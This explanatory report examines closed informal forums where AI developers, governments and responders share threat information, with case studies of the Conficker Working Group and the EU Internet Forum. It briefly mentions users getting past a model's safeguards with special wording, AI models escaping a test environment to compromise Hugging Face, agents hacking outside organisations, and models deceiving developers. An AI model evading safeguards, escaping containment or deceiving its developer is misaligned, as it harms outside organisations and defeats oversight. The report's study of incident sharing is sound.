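# Closed informal forums linking AI developers, governments and incident responders

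## What a closed informal forum is and what it is for

A closed informal forum is a recurring meeting or private channel where selected companies, officials and technical specialists tell each other about threats in confidence, without being legally required to. Computer security firms and internet platforms used such forums well before AI developers did.

An invented case shows the problem these forums address. A company that runs a large AI model notices about forty accounts, all using prepaid cards from one issuer, that keep asking the model for code to break into hospital networks. The users have found wording that gets past the model's safeguards. The company closes the accounts, and as far as it can tell, nobody has yet broken into a hospital. But the group can sign up with a rival developer the same afternoon, and the same wording may work there. The rival doesn't know the wording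 or the card issuer, and no law requires the company to share them. It is also unclear which government office would want to hear about an attack that has not happened.

A forum is closed and informal when a convener (the body that invites members and sets the agenda) chooses who takes part, members share what they hear only within agreed limits, and no law requires anyone to take part. A public summit also has a guest list, but its speakers talk on the record and it usually produces a declaration. Reports to a regulator are often confidential, but the law requires them. Public incident databases differ most from a closed forum, since anyone may submit or read an entry. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) reviews the best-known databases and finds that they often lack the detail others would need to learn from an incident. It also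 finds that most of the top contributors to one of them, the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database, come from civil society. The company in the invented case has little reason to post the account records it holds in a public database.

### Who takes part and what each knows

Three kinds of organisation meet in these forums. AI developers see the accounts, the requests and the model's answers, and they can cut a user off, but they seldom see what the user does with the answers. Governments may know who the group behind an account is and whether it has attacked anyone before, and they can investigate and arrest, but they see little of what passes through a private company's model. Incident responders, such as a national computer emergency response team, work on the victim's machines to contain and repair the harm. They can identify the weakness the intruder used but usually cannot tell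 whether an AI model wrote the code.

Information about even simple incidents is scattered in this way. In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) cite a study which estimated that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reached the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of all reports and added detail to another 7 per cent. A bird strike happens at one place and time and leaves a mark. Misuse of an AI model (harm that a person does with it, rather than a failure of the model itself) may leave traces in several companies and countries, so the gaps are probably larger.

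### Sharing, reporting and response

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes three activities that people often confuse, and compares them on four points. It is a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
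|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an event, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Many-way | One-way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Keeping authorities aware and able to oversee | Containing and repairing the damage |
| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The affected company's own teams and the parties it affects |

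In the hospital case, telling the rival about the wording is sharing, filing a notice with an authority would be reporting, and closing the accounts is response. Helping a hospital restore its systems if the group does get in would also be response. Closed forums mostly share information, and a few also coordinate response. They do not usually replace a reporting line, and in its slides for a US government workshop that same month, the Forum placed itself entirely outside mandatory reporting.

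The distinction matters most for near-misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Few near-misses will meet the threshold for a formal report, and the brief assigns them to voluntary sharing. It also warns that companies will say less in a forum if speaking there can trigger a reporting duty. The Forum's members have a stake in this argument because they would have to file the reports, and the same brief calls for narrow definitions of a reportable incident, drawn up with the reporting companies' input. But Wei and Heim, of the research organisations RAND and GovAI, reach a similar view from a review of nine American industries, from nuclear power to healthcare. They find that few reporting systems both help an industry learn and hold companies to account, because a company that fears a fine will not volunteer its mistakes. A forum that includes governments faces this difficulty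 because the officials taking part may work for the body that issues the fines, or have colleagues who do.

### What the law already requires

Some reporting duties are in force as of December 2026. Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", a phrase quoted from the law in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce this duty with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).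 It gives developers of frontier models 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the statute's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and will set a limit of 72 hours, or 24 where life is at risk.

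The two American laws would probably not cover the hospital case. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) counts four things as critical safety incidents: access to or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury; loss of control of a model with the same result; harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than fifty people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage; and a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises such a risk. The hospital case, with forty closed accounts and no victim, fits none of these. California's definition, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) summarises it, is also based on catastrophic risk and on loss of control that injures or kills. Even if a report did qualify, both states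 let the receiving office pass it to other parts of government but don't send it to the rival developer who needs the warning.

In the EU the boundary is harder to place. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI disclosed the event to the AI Office, and argues that the Act did require a report but may not for the next such incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* covered a second incident, known as "RubyGems". It quoted a Commission spokesperson in September as saying that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear on how grave an incident must be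 before the duty to report applies. The company and its regulator were therefore already talking about an incident while it was unclear whether it had to be reported. By October the AI Office was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

### How members keep confidences

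These forums rely mainly on two conventions, which protect different things. The first, the Chatham House Rule, is named after a policy institute in London. Under the Rule, people at a meeting may use what they learn but may not disclose who said it, whom that person works for, or who else attended. If the company describes the hospital accounts at such a meeting, the rival's representative may then block the wording, and may even tell a newspaper about the accounts, as long as the source stays hidden. The Rule protects the speaker less well in a small group, where an outsider who knows the membership can often guess who spoke. Chatham House holds some events "off the record" when the Rule is not strict enough.

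The second convention governs how widely recipients may share the information. The standard for this is the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of such teams. TLP, now in version 2.0, has four labels, one of which has a stricter variant. The sender puts the label directly before the text and, in an email, also in the subject line. Suppose the company sends the forum this message: "Accounts using prepaid cards from issuer X are getting break-in code for hospital systems with the following wording." The label determines what a recipient may do with it.

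- TLP:RED limits the message to the individuals who receive it. If the company reads it out at a meeting, the rival's representative may not repeat it even to the colleagues who screen accounts.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT lets the representative tell those colleagues, if they need to know, and nobody outside the firm.
- TLP:AMBER adds the organisation's clients, again on a need-to-know basis. A security firm in the forum could warn the hospitals it protects, and a national response team could warn the hospitals in its care.
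- TLP:GREEN opens the message to the wider community of peers and partner organisations, though not through any public channel. If nobody has said which community, FIRST assumes cybersecurity and defence.
- TLP:CLEAR lets anyone publish it.

One of the amber labels looks right for this message. Under red, the rival would be informed but unable to act, while green would let a very large number of people see a working method. The sender may add further limits, and a recipient who wants to share the message more widely than the label allows must ask first.

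Both conventions rest on trust. FIRST's standard sets no penalty for a breach, so a sender's practical remedy is to stop sharing information. The labels are also not meant to affect freedom-of-information law, so an official who takes a TLP:RED note back to a ministry may create a record that a journalist can request. Only a statute can guarantee that the record is exempt from such requests.

### The argument over closed talks

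Nine cases, six from computer security and online harms and three from AI, offer evidence for and against closed informal forums. Supporters first argue that a company will describe its own failure more fully to people who will not fine it or publish what it says. The best evidence for this in Wei and Heim's review comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration handed its voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can guarantee anonymity, and Wei and Heim credit this arrangement with winning the trust of people who report. This supports only part of the claim, because a developer in a forum has competitors listening and a pilot who writes to NASA does not. Supporters still have to show that forum members told each other things they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

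It is easier to argue that forums speed up warnings. Someone who already has the right person's number can pass on a warning in minutes, whereas California allows 15 days for an ordinary report. In some cases there are records of how fast a forum moved and whether the recipients acted, but in others the only evidence is the members' own accounts.

Disclosure can also instruct attackers, since anyone who reads the wording in the hospital case can try it. Wei and Heim usefully distinguish between details of security weaknesses, and perhaps of misuse, which are risky to circulate, and safety hazards, which an industry learns from by sharing. There is good reason to keep the wording secret, but much less reason to conceal, say, a case where a model deleted a customer's files by accident. A forum that treats both alike keeps more from the public than it needs to.

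Critics ask who checks what these forums do. Outsiders usually learn of a forum's successes from the forum itself. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's brief credits its members' sharing agreement with "concrete safety and security improvements" but doesn't describe any of them. Formal reporting is not very open either, since California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. But from 2028 New York's office must give the governor and legislative leaders an anonymised yearly account, which a voluntary forum doesn't have to give anyone.

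A start-up outside the forum gets no warning about the wording, and a group that the large developers have shut out may well turn to that start-up next. Members also gain regular access to officials who may be writing the rules for the whole industry. So it matters who chose each forum's members and whether the warnings reached anyone else.

The last objection is that officials can use private meetings to press companies into doing what no law requires, which Americans call jawboning. The company is free to refuse, but the official's government may also investigate it, regulate it or buy from it. A user who loses an account because of such a request may never learn of it. To outsiders, the request can look exactly like a warning between partners, and the cases differ considerably in how well anyone could later tell the two apart.

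## The Conficker Working Group: responders and companies against a computer worm

Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone opening a file. It appeared in November 2008 and entered Windows machines through a flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks earlier, but many owners had not installed the patch. By the end of December the worm had infected more than a million computers, and it soon reached Britain's Ministry of Defence and the French and German militaries. The main history of the episode is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned. Its estimates of the number of machines infected at the peak range from five million to fifteen million.

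At first the worm did little except spread. But its unknown author could send new instructions to all the infected machines at once and use this large network, or botnet, to steal passwords, send spam or attack the internet's infrastructure. In early 2009 security researchers, Microsoft and the companies that run the internet's address system formed a closed volunteer group, which became known as the Conficker Working Group, to block those instructions.

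### How the group blocked the worm's orders

An infected machine has to find its author's server before it can take orders. Earlier botnets relied on a few dozen fixed addresses, which defenders learned to block. Conficker worked out new ones every day:

1. Each infected machine ran the same formula for that day's date and got the same list of 250 web addresses, random-looking strings under endings such as .com and .info.
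2. The author could run the formula in advance, register one of the addresses and put new instructions there.
3. The machines tried the list every three hours. A machine that reached the author's server would load any file that carried the author's digital signature.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) point out in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that the worm's author needed only one working address, while the defenders had to block all 250. But every copy of the worm contained the formula, and several researchers had recovered it by mid-December by taking the code apart, according to *Secrecy versus Openness* (Schmidt, 2014), a doctoral thesis based on interviews with people who fought the worm. The defenders could now compute each day's list in advance, register the addresses themselves and point them at "sinkholes", servers that record which machines contact them and send back no orders. The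 signature prevented the defenders from sending the machines their own commands.

The first difficulty was the cost of registering addresses. The security firm FireEye had recently tried the same method on another botnet, Srizbi, and lost control of it after about two weeks because it could not keep paying for addresses. Against Conficker, a firm called Support Intelligence was registering 500 addresses a day, as many as the worm's first two versions generated together. One of Schmidt's interviewees put the average price at about 60 cents, so the bill was roughly $300 a day. On 28 January 2009, Support Intelligence asked for help from ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the internet's addresses.

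Six days later ICANN's managers met Microsoft, researchers, an FBI representative and the operators of .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz at a conference in Atlanta. According to ICANN's own account, *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), they planned for researchers to produce the daily lists and for each registry (the organisation that keeps the master list for one ending) to block the addresses on its own system. ICANN waived its fees. When the group announced itself on 12 February, it had already registered every address the worm would generate over the next ten days. Member organisations ran six sinkholes, according to CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009), and some internet providers used the sinkholes' records to identify infected computers.

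### From 500 addresses a day to 50,500

The worm's author responded with a new version. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) dates its discovery to 4 March and calls it Conficker.D, though most of the working group called it C.

| Version | First seen | Addresses a day | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | November 2008 | 250 | 5 |
| B | December 2008 | 250 | 8 |
| C | February–March 2009 | 50,000, from 1 April | about 110 |

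With A and B still running, the group now had to block 50,500 addresses a day, or more than 18 million a year. At 60 cents each, that would have cost about $30,000 a day.

Each machine infected with version C tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 addresses, which helped the defenders, because an address they missed would reach only about one machine in a hundred that day. Missing a whole registry was far more dangerous. If the addresses were spread evenly, each ending had about 450 a day. The worm's author could register all 450 under one unguarded ending and reach nearly every machine, since the chance of missing any given one would be 0.99 to the power of 450, or about 1 per cent. The group therefore had four weeks to enlist almost every registry on the list.

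Most of the new endings belonged to countries and territories, and no contract or law let ICANN compel their registries to act, so it had to persuade them. The group wrote a briefing, the "go pack", that explained the threat and what each registry should do. ICANN's staff delivered it through whatever contacts they had, some of which were out of date. Some registries were small university offices where running the country's ending was a side job. Some wanted a court order first, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. Version B already used China's .cn ending, and China had agreed quickly, but it kept its own sinkhole data, and sharing that data with the Americans became a point of conflict.

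Nothing happened on 1 April. The Rendon Group writes that the Conficker Working Group had blocked every address, but this is hard to reconcile with its report that a few registries thought the request would break their national rules. Perhaps the worm's author didn't use any addresses that were left open.

The formula also produced addresses that already had owners. One belonged to Southwest Airlines, which redirected it before 13 March, when millions of infected machines were due to contact it. If the group could not establish that a site was legitimate, the registry or the seller of the address took it down, with no regulator overseeing the decision. A few legitimate owners lost their sites this way and complained. The group appears to have restored the sites promptly, but the evidence comes from the group's side.

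### Trust without a contract

Members signed no contract to join, and the group had no legal mandate and no budget of its own. Most of the core members already knew each other. One of them estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of the people involved would also be in other similar efforts. They worked through conference calls and a mailing list set up by the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks botnets. Newcomers could join if existing members could vouch for them.

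The group grew out of closed security lists that, according to Schmidt, admit new members through vouching. One or more members propose a candidate, and on some lists anyone may object. Members who vouch for someone risk losing the others' trust if the newcomer leaks. Members need the sender's consent to pass on what they read, even to a colleague in the same firm, so the default is about as strict as the Traffic Light Protocol's red label. On NSP-Sec, a list of about 250 people who run large networks, members expect a competitor's staff to cut off an attack when asked, without demanding evidence. One interviewee said that people on the list trusted each other more than their own employers. The main penalty for a breach is exclusion, which is serious for people who need these contacts to do their jobs.

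FIRST, the association that maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, connects whole response teams, whereas many of these lists admit people as individuals. The two overlap. In August 2006, members of FIRST, NSP-Sec and similar networks met at a workshop on botnets, along with some of the people who later led the work on Conficker. Links between teams let an overwhelmed team pass work to others, as Estonia's national team did with teams abroad when attackers flooded the country's websites in 2007. The address registries had no comparable network in 2009, so ICANN had to search country by country for the right person.

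Vouching worked less well as the group grew. By late March at least 300 people were on the main list, and some members worried that the worm's author was one of them. The group had split into subgroups in mid-March, each with its own list, and had vetted members again. About a dozen people made the main decisions, while others analysed the code, registered addresses, managed the sinkhole data, dealt with the press or, from April, worked on cleaning infected machines. Even so, Piscitello thinks it unlikely that anyone knew everyone involved, and found that members did not consistently classify or encrypt sensitive information.

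Choosing members through personal acquaintance also kept useful people out. The research institute SRI published one of the most important analyses of the worm on 4 February, when none of its staff belonged to the group. A researcher who joined later said that at first "nobody invited us".

No one could give orders either. The members were volunteers, many working nights and weekends, and they could leave if pressed. In March they failed to register two or three addresses in time (The Rendon Group gives both figures), which let the worm's author move more machines to version C. Several members thought that two or three paid staff might have prevented some of these errors.

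### What the lessons-learned study found

The Rendon Group, a contractor, interviewed fifteen members and asked each the same seven questions, including what had worked, what had not and whether the group had met its goals. The interviewees and other core members then reviewed the draft, and the core members helped write the recommendations. The study's judgements come largely from members of the group it assesses, although an announcement on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, describes the research as independent. None of the fifteen is listed in the study as a government official or as staff of a national registry. Schmidt also found some small factual errors in the study. For example, he dates the start of the group's mailing list to mid-December, about six weeks earlier than the study does.

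All but one of the interviewees considered the group a full or qualified success at its main task, which was to keep the author from commanding the infected machines. The record mostly supports them for versions A and B, apart from the lapses in March. It is weaker for version C, whose machines could also pass files to each other without using any address. In April the author used this route to install a program that sold fake antivirus software. Close to a million people bought it, according to Asghari and colleagues, and in 2011 police in several countries arrested people linked to the $72 million scheme. Registering addresses could not stop these transfers. According to Schmidt, however, the Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, contributed methods of blocking them by planting false entries in the machines' lists of one another. It is also uncertain how hard the author tried.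 The press attention alone may have been a deterrent, and the study concedes that the author did not seem to have made a full effort.

Members spoke bluntly about the effort to clean infected machines, which one called an "absolute failure". Outsiders can check this against the sinkholes' logs. Asghari and colleagues analysed the logs up to September 2014 and found nearly a million machines still infected, six years after the worm appeared. They could see no effect from the centres that several countries had set up to help people remove such infections.

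The two results differed because the registries in the group could block an address themselves, but the infected computers belonged to millions of strangers, many of whom ran unlicensed copies of Windows and did not install updates. Removing the worm remotely would have meant breaking into those computers, which was mostly illegal. The group could only ask internet providers to contact their customers, and it did so unsystematically, through personal connections.

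Members criticized governments too. One described the American contribution as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". That is an exaggeration, since the FBI had someone in Atlanta, federal money paid for SRI's research and a few members traded information with officials they knew. But the federal response team, US-CERT, joined the mailing list only in mid-March, and most members who raised the subject said that information flowed to the government and not back. Some found their research copied word for word into classified briefings without credit. The study does not include any official's account, although President Obama spoke in May 2009 of the federal agencies' "disorganized response to Conficker". Members disagreed on a remedy. Some wanted more government help, while others feared that an American lead would make it harder to work with other countries.

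### What members did not have to reveal

Members of the Conficker Working Group had to share few secrets. The worm spread indiscriminately, so any firm with a monitoring system had its own copy to study, and Microsoft had already announced the flaw in Windows. A registry could block a domain name made of meaningless letters without revealing anything to a competitor. By contrast, the AI developer in the hospital case would have to tell a rival how its safeguards had failed and what it knew about its customers.

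Companies in the group competed and quarrelled over who would get credit in the press. Several members also worried that antitrust law might apply to companies working together on a security threat. Schmidt finds that antivirus firms usually exchange samples of new malware within two or three days but keep their analysis tools to themselves. Independent researchers sometimes hold back a discovery because a company might announce it as its own.

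Some infected companies set their firewalls to block calls to the sinkholes, to keep the group from counting the infected machines on their networks. According to Schmidt, the companies' internal rules forbade them to reveal weaknesses to outsiders.

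## The EU Internet Forum: closed meetings of ministers and platforms

The EU Internet Forum is a series of mostly closed meetings at which the European Commission, the EU's executive, brings together interior ministers, police and internet companies to discuss terrorist propaganda and other harmful material online. The volunteers who fought Conficker complained that governments did too little, whereas the companies in the Forum were dealing with a body that could propose binding laws if it was dissatisfied with their cooperation. The Commission proposed such rules in 2018.

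### From a private dinner to a formal launch

The Commission announced in January 2014 that it would set up a forum with the main internet companies, and it began with a dinner. On 8 October 2014, Home Affairs Commissioner Cecilia Malmström and Italy's interior minister, Angelino Alfano, hosted home affairs ministers and senior representatives of Google, Facebook, Twitter and Microsoft, according to EU Reporter's *Informal ministerial dinner with IT companies* (2014). Islamic State was then publishing videos of beheadings, and Malmström said the next morning that the companies had explained how they worked together to keep such videos off their services, according to EUobserver's *Internet giants discuss jihad with EU ministers*.

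Officials and companies met again on 7 May 2015 to plan the Forum. The European Commission's *Preparatory meeting of the EU Internet Forum* (2015) records that they agreed on two priorities. One was "counter narratives", messages that argue against extremist propaganda. The other was finding and removing content that broke the companies' own terms and conditions. The companies also asked European authorities to coordinate their removal requests better, because small firms in particular had few staff to answer them. A second preparatory meeting in July brought in counter-terrorism officials from the member states, Europol (the EU's police agency) and the social network Ask.fm.

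The formal launch followed on 3 December 2015, three weeks after the Paris attacks. By then Dimitris Avramopoulos had succeeded Malmström. According to the European Commission's minutes, *Launch of EU Internet Forum* (2016), he urged everyone present to support Europol's new Internet Referral Unit and stressed that the public should be able to report worrying material. Justice Commissioner Věra Jourová asked the companies to commit to removing hate speech. At the end, Avramopoulos urged participants to carry out the meeting's conclusions "as far as they practicably could". The companies welcomed the initiative, but the Commission blacked out most of what they and the ministers said in the minutes.

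The referral unit gave the Forum's general requests a practical form. Europol's *2021 EU IRU Transparency Report* (2022) sets out the procedure:

1. Staff find a suspect item themselves, or a member state sends them one.
2. They check it by hand against Europol's mandate, the EU's directive on terrorism and the platform's terms of service.
3. If they decide to refer it, they send the company the web address and their reasons, and ask for a review.
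4. The company decides, under its own terms, whether to remove the item. It has no legal duty to do so.

### The dispute over secrecy

European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of digital rights groups, asked the Commission on 20 April 2015 for the names of the companies taking part, the Forum's objectives and the minutes of its meetings. EU law gives the public a right to see the institutions' documents, with exceptions. EDRi's Kirsten Fiedler corresponded with the Commission through a public website, where the exchange is still available as *Forum with the Internet service providers community* (Fiedler, 2015).

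The Commission replied on 11 May that it had no such documents because the Forum did not yet exist. The Commission had held the first preparatory meeting four days earlier. When it released the report of that meeting in July, Fiedler noticed a reference to earlier meetings in 2014. Fiedler asked about those, and EDRi obtained the minutes of the dinner as a result. EDRi's *Chronology of events and the full list of documents received* (2016) shows that one answer arrived 27 working days late.

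| Document | What EDRi received | The Commission's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of the October 2014 dinner | A version without the speakers' names, their organisations and some of their positions | Public security; decisions still under discussion |
| List of participants, July 2015 | A version without personal names | Personal data |
| Note to the Commissioner, 10 June 2015, and concept note for the launch | Nothing at first, then parts of both in November 2015 | Public security; decisions still under discussion |

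Matthias Ruete, the European Commission's director-general for home affairs, explained the cuts to the dinner minutes in a letter, *Your application for access to documents* (2015). He argued that terrorist groups could read about planned measures and find ways around them. He also wrote that the companies had shared information in confidence and might stop cooperating if the Commission published it. Hiding the speakers' names is consistent with the Chatham House Rule, but the Commission also removed positions and possible follow-up actions, which participants could have repeated under that Rule.

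In February 2016, EDRi took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. *EU Ombudsman complaint* (Fiedler, 2016) covered five requests. Fiedler objected to the delays and to the Commission's claim that it needed to deliberate free from "external pressure". She pointed out that the Commission was discussing the same matters with companies, which are also external. She also wanted the Commission to open the Forum to civil society.

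In her reply, *Complaint 292/2016/PMC* (O'Reilly, 2016), the Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, opened an inquiry into only the June note and the concept note. She agreed that the Commission had repeatedly missed its deadlines and that this is generally maladministration. But she did not see enough reason for a separate inquiry, partly because she had already examined such delays across the EU institutions. She could not consider EDRi's demand to open up the Forum because EDRi had not first made it to the Commission.

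One of her legal officers then inspected the full text of both documents, according to Chaimowicz's *Report on the European Ombudsman's inspection of documents concerning complaint 292/2016/PMC* (2016). The Commission classed them as confidential, so EDRi still could not see them. In June 2016 O'Reilly sent the Commission a preliminary assessment saying it was unclear how publishing the missing passages would actually harm public security. She did not accept that the topic's closeness to security was enough to justify withholding them, and she said the Commission had not explained what outside influence it feared. This account of her view comes from the Commission's reply, which O'Reilly forwarded to EDRi that October.

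In that reply the Commission stood by its decision. It argued that publication would have alerted terrorists to measures before they started and upset companies that had not yet agreed to the ideas in the two documents. It said the launch might not have happened if those companies had withdrawn. It added that several of the ideas were never carried out, and that the EU's courts allow institutions wide discretion on public security.

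The Commission's concrete evidence of danger was weaker. It cited an Islamic State video that threatened the heads of Facebook and Twitter, and attached two press articles about it. But the video was a response to the companies closing accounts, which was public knowledge, not to anything they had said in a meeting. In one of the articles, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says he is worried "but not because of the video". Both articles date from February 2016, although the Commission insisted elsewhere in the same reply that the Ombudsman should judge its refusal by the situation in November 2015. The argument about the companies' goodwill is more plausible but hard to test, since only the companies know what would have made them leave.

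The Ombudsman decided the case on 5 July 2017. EDRi's *EU Internet Forum against terrorist content and hate speech online* (2016), a document collection that the group kept updating, gives the date of the decision but not the result. It still lists only redacted versions of the June note and the concept note.

The Commission later disclosed more about the Forum's meetings. In January 2022 Max Bank of the campaign group LobbyControl asked for a list of the meetings held in 2020 and 2021, with their participants and topics. The exchange, *meetings and participants of the EU Internet Forum* (Bank, 2022), ends with 28 attachments, including agendas for meetings on video games, the way algorithms spread content, and emergency exercises. The Commission again redacted the participant lists. Bank had not asked for minutes, so the release shows only that an outsider could by then find out when the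 Forum met and what it planned to discuss.

### Removing speech without a judge

The secrecy mattered to EDRi mainly because it thought the Forum was discussing the censorship of online content by private companies "without any judicial process", an objection it made in *EU Commission under investigation for EU Internet Forum documents*. A platform's terms of service can forbid speech that the law allows, so if an official points to a lawful post, the platform can delete it under those terms without a court examining it.

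EDRi also saw a constitutional problem, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires limits on free expression to have a basis in law. By EDRi's account, the Commission regarded whatever companies did after persuasion as voluntary, and so outside this requirement. In *Commission responds to Ombudsman investigation on EU Internet Forum*, EDRi tried to use the Commission's secrecy against it, arguing that if terrorists could "circumvent" the measures under discussion, those measures must restrict communication, and the Commission should at least publish their legal basis. That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because a restriction may still be the company's own. The disagreement is over how much pressure an official can apply before the state shares responsibility for the result, and the passages that would help to settle it are redacted from the minutes.

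The Commission argued in its defence that companies were free to refuse to remove content. Removals were for breaches of the companies' own terms, and Europol left the final decision to them. Responding to the charge that it had shut out civil society, the Commission told the Ombudsman that the Forum worked with the Radicalisation Awareness Network, an EU-backed group of people who work to prevent extremism. It conceded that this did not make the Forum open to civil society organisations in general.

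Neither the Commission nor EDRi published what an outsider would need to judge how much lawful speech disappeared. *Opening remarks by Commissioner Avramopoulos at the 5th Ministerial Meeting* (Avramopoulos, 2019) reports that the referral unit had identified 112,553 items and made 107,212 decisions to refer, or about 95 per cent. These figures don't show how many items the companies removed or how many were illegal. EDRi's *The tale of the fight for transparency in the EU Internet Forum* (2017) says that voluntary removal would lead, or had already led, almost automatically to the deletion of legal content. It gives no examples, and the claim is about the code of conduct on hate speech that the Commission and four companies agreed in May 2016, not about terrorist material.

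The Commission had invited EDRi to some of the Forum's early discussions on hate speech, but never to those on terrorism, and then left it out of the negotiations over that code. EDRi and another campaign group, Access Now, withdrew from the Forum on the day the code was published. This kept their names off an agreement they opposed, but the Forum lost two of its best-informed critics.

### A procedure for the hours after an attack

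In March 2019 a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook, and copies spread faster than platforms could delete them. The Forum's main response was the EU Crisis Protocol, a voluntary plan for containing such material. Tech Against Terrorism (2019), which helps platforms deal with terrorist use and took part in the test, reports that Europol tested a draft that September with member states and companies including Facebook, Google, Telegram and two small file- and text-sharing sites. On 7 October the Forum's participants committed to the protocol. EU Reporter's *Fighting #Terrorism online* (2019) lists Facebook, Twitter, Google, Microsoft, Dropbox, JustPaste.it and Snap among the companies, but not Telegram, though the list may be incomplete.

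The European Commission's *The revised EU Crisis Protocol* (2023) describes four steps in the version of May 2023:

1. **Detection.** Somebody identifies an event as a crisis, after judging how many countries it touches and how likely the material is to go viral.
2. **Notification.** A platform that notices the problem first alerts the affected member states, Europol or both. If the authorities notice it first, they alert the platforms, and also any country outside the EU that the crisis affects.
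3. **Coordination.** Europol sets up a crisis team. National police prepare operational plans, refer items to platforms in real time, circulate links and hashtags, and keep a log. Police and platforms tell each other, voluntarily, what they have done to remove the material.
4. **Post-crisis report.** Everyone directly involved assesses the response together and looks for gaps.

National authorities also tell the public what is happening. The 2023 version simplified the criteria for activation (the formal decision to start the procedure). It also asks platforms to keep copies of the content they remove, so that a court can review it and users can seek redress. This partly addresses EDRi's complaint.

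Police practitioners told Europol in a 2020 consultation that they lacked guidance on how to carry out the protocol. Europol issued a manual, the "playbook", in March 2021, about seventeen months after the companies and governments had committed to the protocol. In November 2021 it ran an online exercise with its counterparts from 29 member states and partner countries and with 13 internet companies. One aim was to see what happens when several emergency procedures start at once, because the industry has its own procedure. The exercise took place under the Chatham House Rule, and Europol gave the report to participants.

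On 4 March 2026 ministers and companies endorsed a successor, the EU Online Crisis Response Framework, which is still voluntary. The European Commission's *10th EU Internet Forum Ministerial Meeting* (2026) presents early warning alerts and more protection for victims as its main additions. EU Reporter's *Commissioner Brunner convenes the 10th EU Internet Forum Ministerial Meeting* calls the alerts a "pre-alert system". According to the Government of Ireland's *EU Internet Forum in Brussels* (2026), police in a member state can warn other Forum members as soon as they suspect a terrorist or violent extremist attack, before anyone knows whether it will become an online crisis.

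If police are called to a shooting and suspect a terrorist motive, an alert can now reach platforms when there may not yet be any video, which gives them time to put moderators on watch. Under the older protocol, the procedure began once somebody had judged the event a crisis. More of these early alerts will turn out to be mistaken. That does little harm if a platform only watches more closely, but an overcautious one might start removing witnesses' footage or news reports. The Commission says that the Framework upholds freedom of expression and the right to information, but it does not describe how platforms should tell such material from propaganda in the first hour.

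Little public evidence shows how the protocol has worked in real attacks. Europol's account of its work on the protocol in 2021 covers the playbook and the exercise but no activation. The Commission wrote that the 2023 revision drew on lessons learned, without naming the events behind them, and its announcement of the 2026 Framework doesn't name any attack in which the protocol was used. The fourth step should produce the reports an outsider would want to see, but the 2023 factsheet mentions only a "possible" wider debriefing with transparency towards the public. These documents therefore don't establish how often the protocol has been used, or whether it led to anything being removed sooner than the platforms would have done alone.

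### From requests to orders

In September 2018, a year before the companies committed to the protocol, the Commission decided that voluntary removal was not enough and proposed a law to get terrorist content off the web within an hour. *5th Ministerial Meeting of the EU Internet Forum in Luxembourg* (2019) covers both the proposal and the voluntary plan. The EU adopted the law in April 2021 as Regulation 2021/784, and it has applied since June 2022.

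Under Article 3 of the Regulation, a national authority can order a company that hosts content for the public to remove an item, or block it throughout the EU, within one hour of receiving the order. A company that persistently fails to obey risks a fine of up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The company and the content's author can both challenge the order in court. This gives removal the legal basis that EDRi had demanded, but a judge does not have to approve each order beforehand, because each country may choose the police or an administrative body to issue them.

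| | Referral | Removal order |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends it | Europol or a national referral unit | A national authority with powers under the Regulation |
| Test the company applies | Its own terms of service | None; it must obey or go to court |
| Time limit | None | One hour |
| Penalty for refusing | None | A fine |

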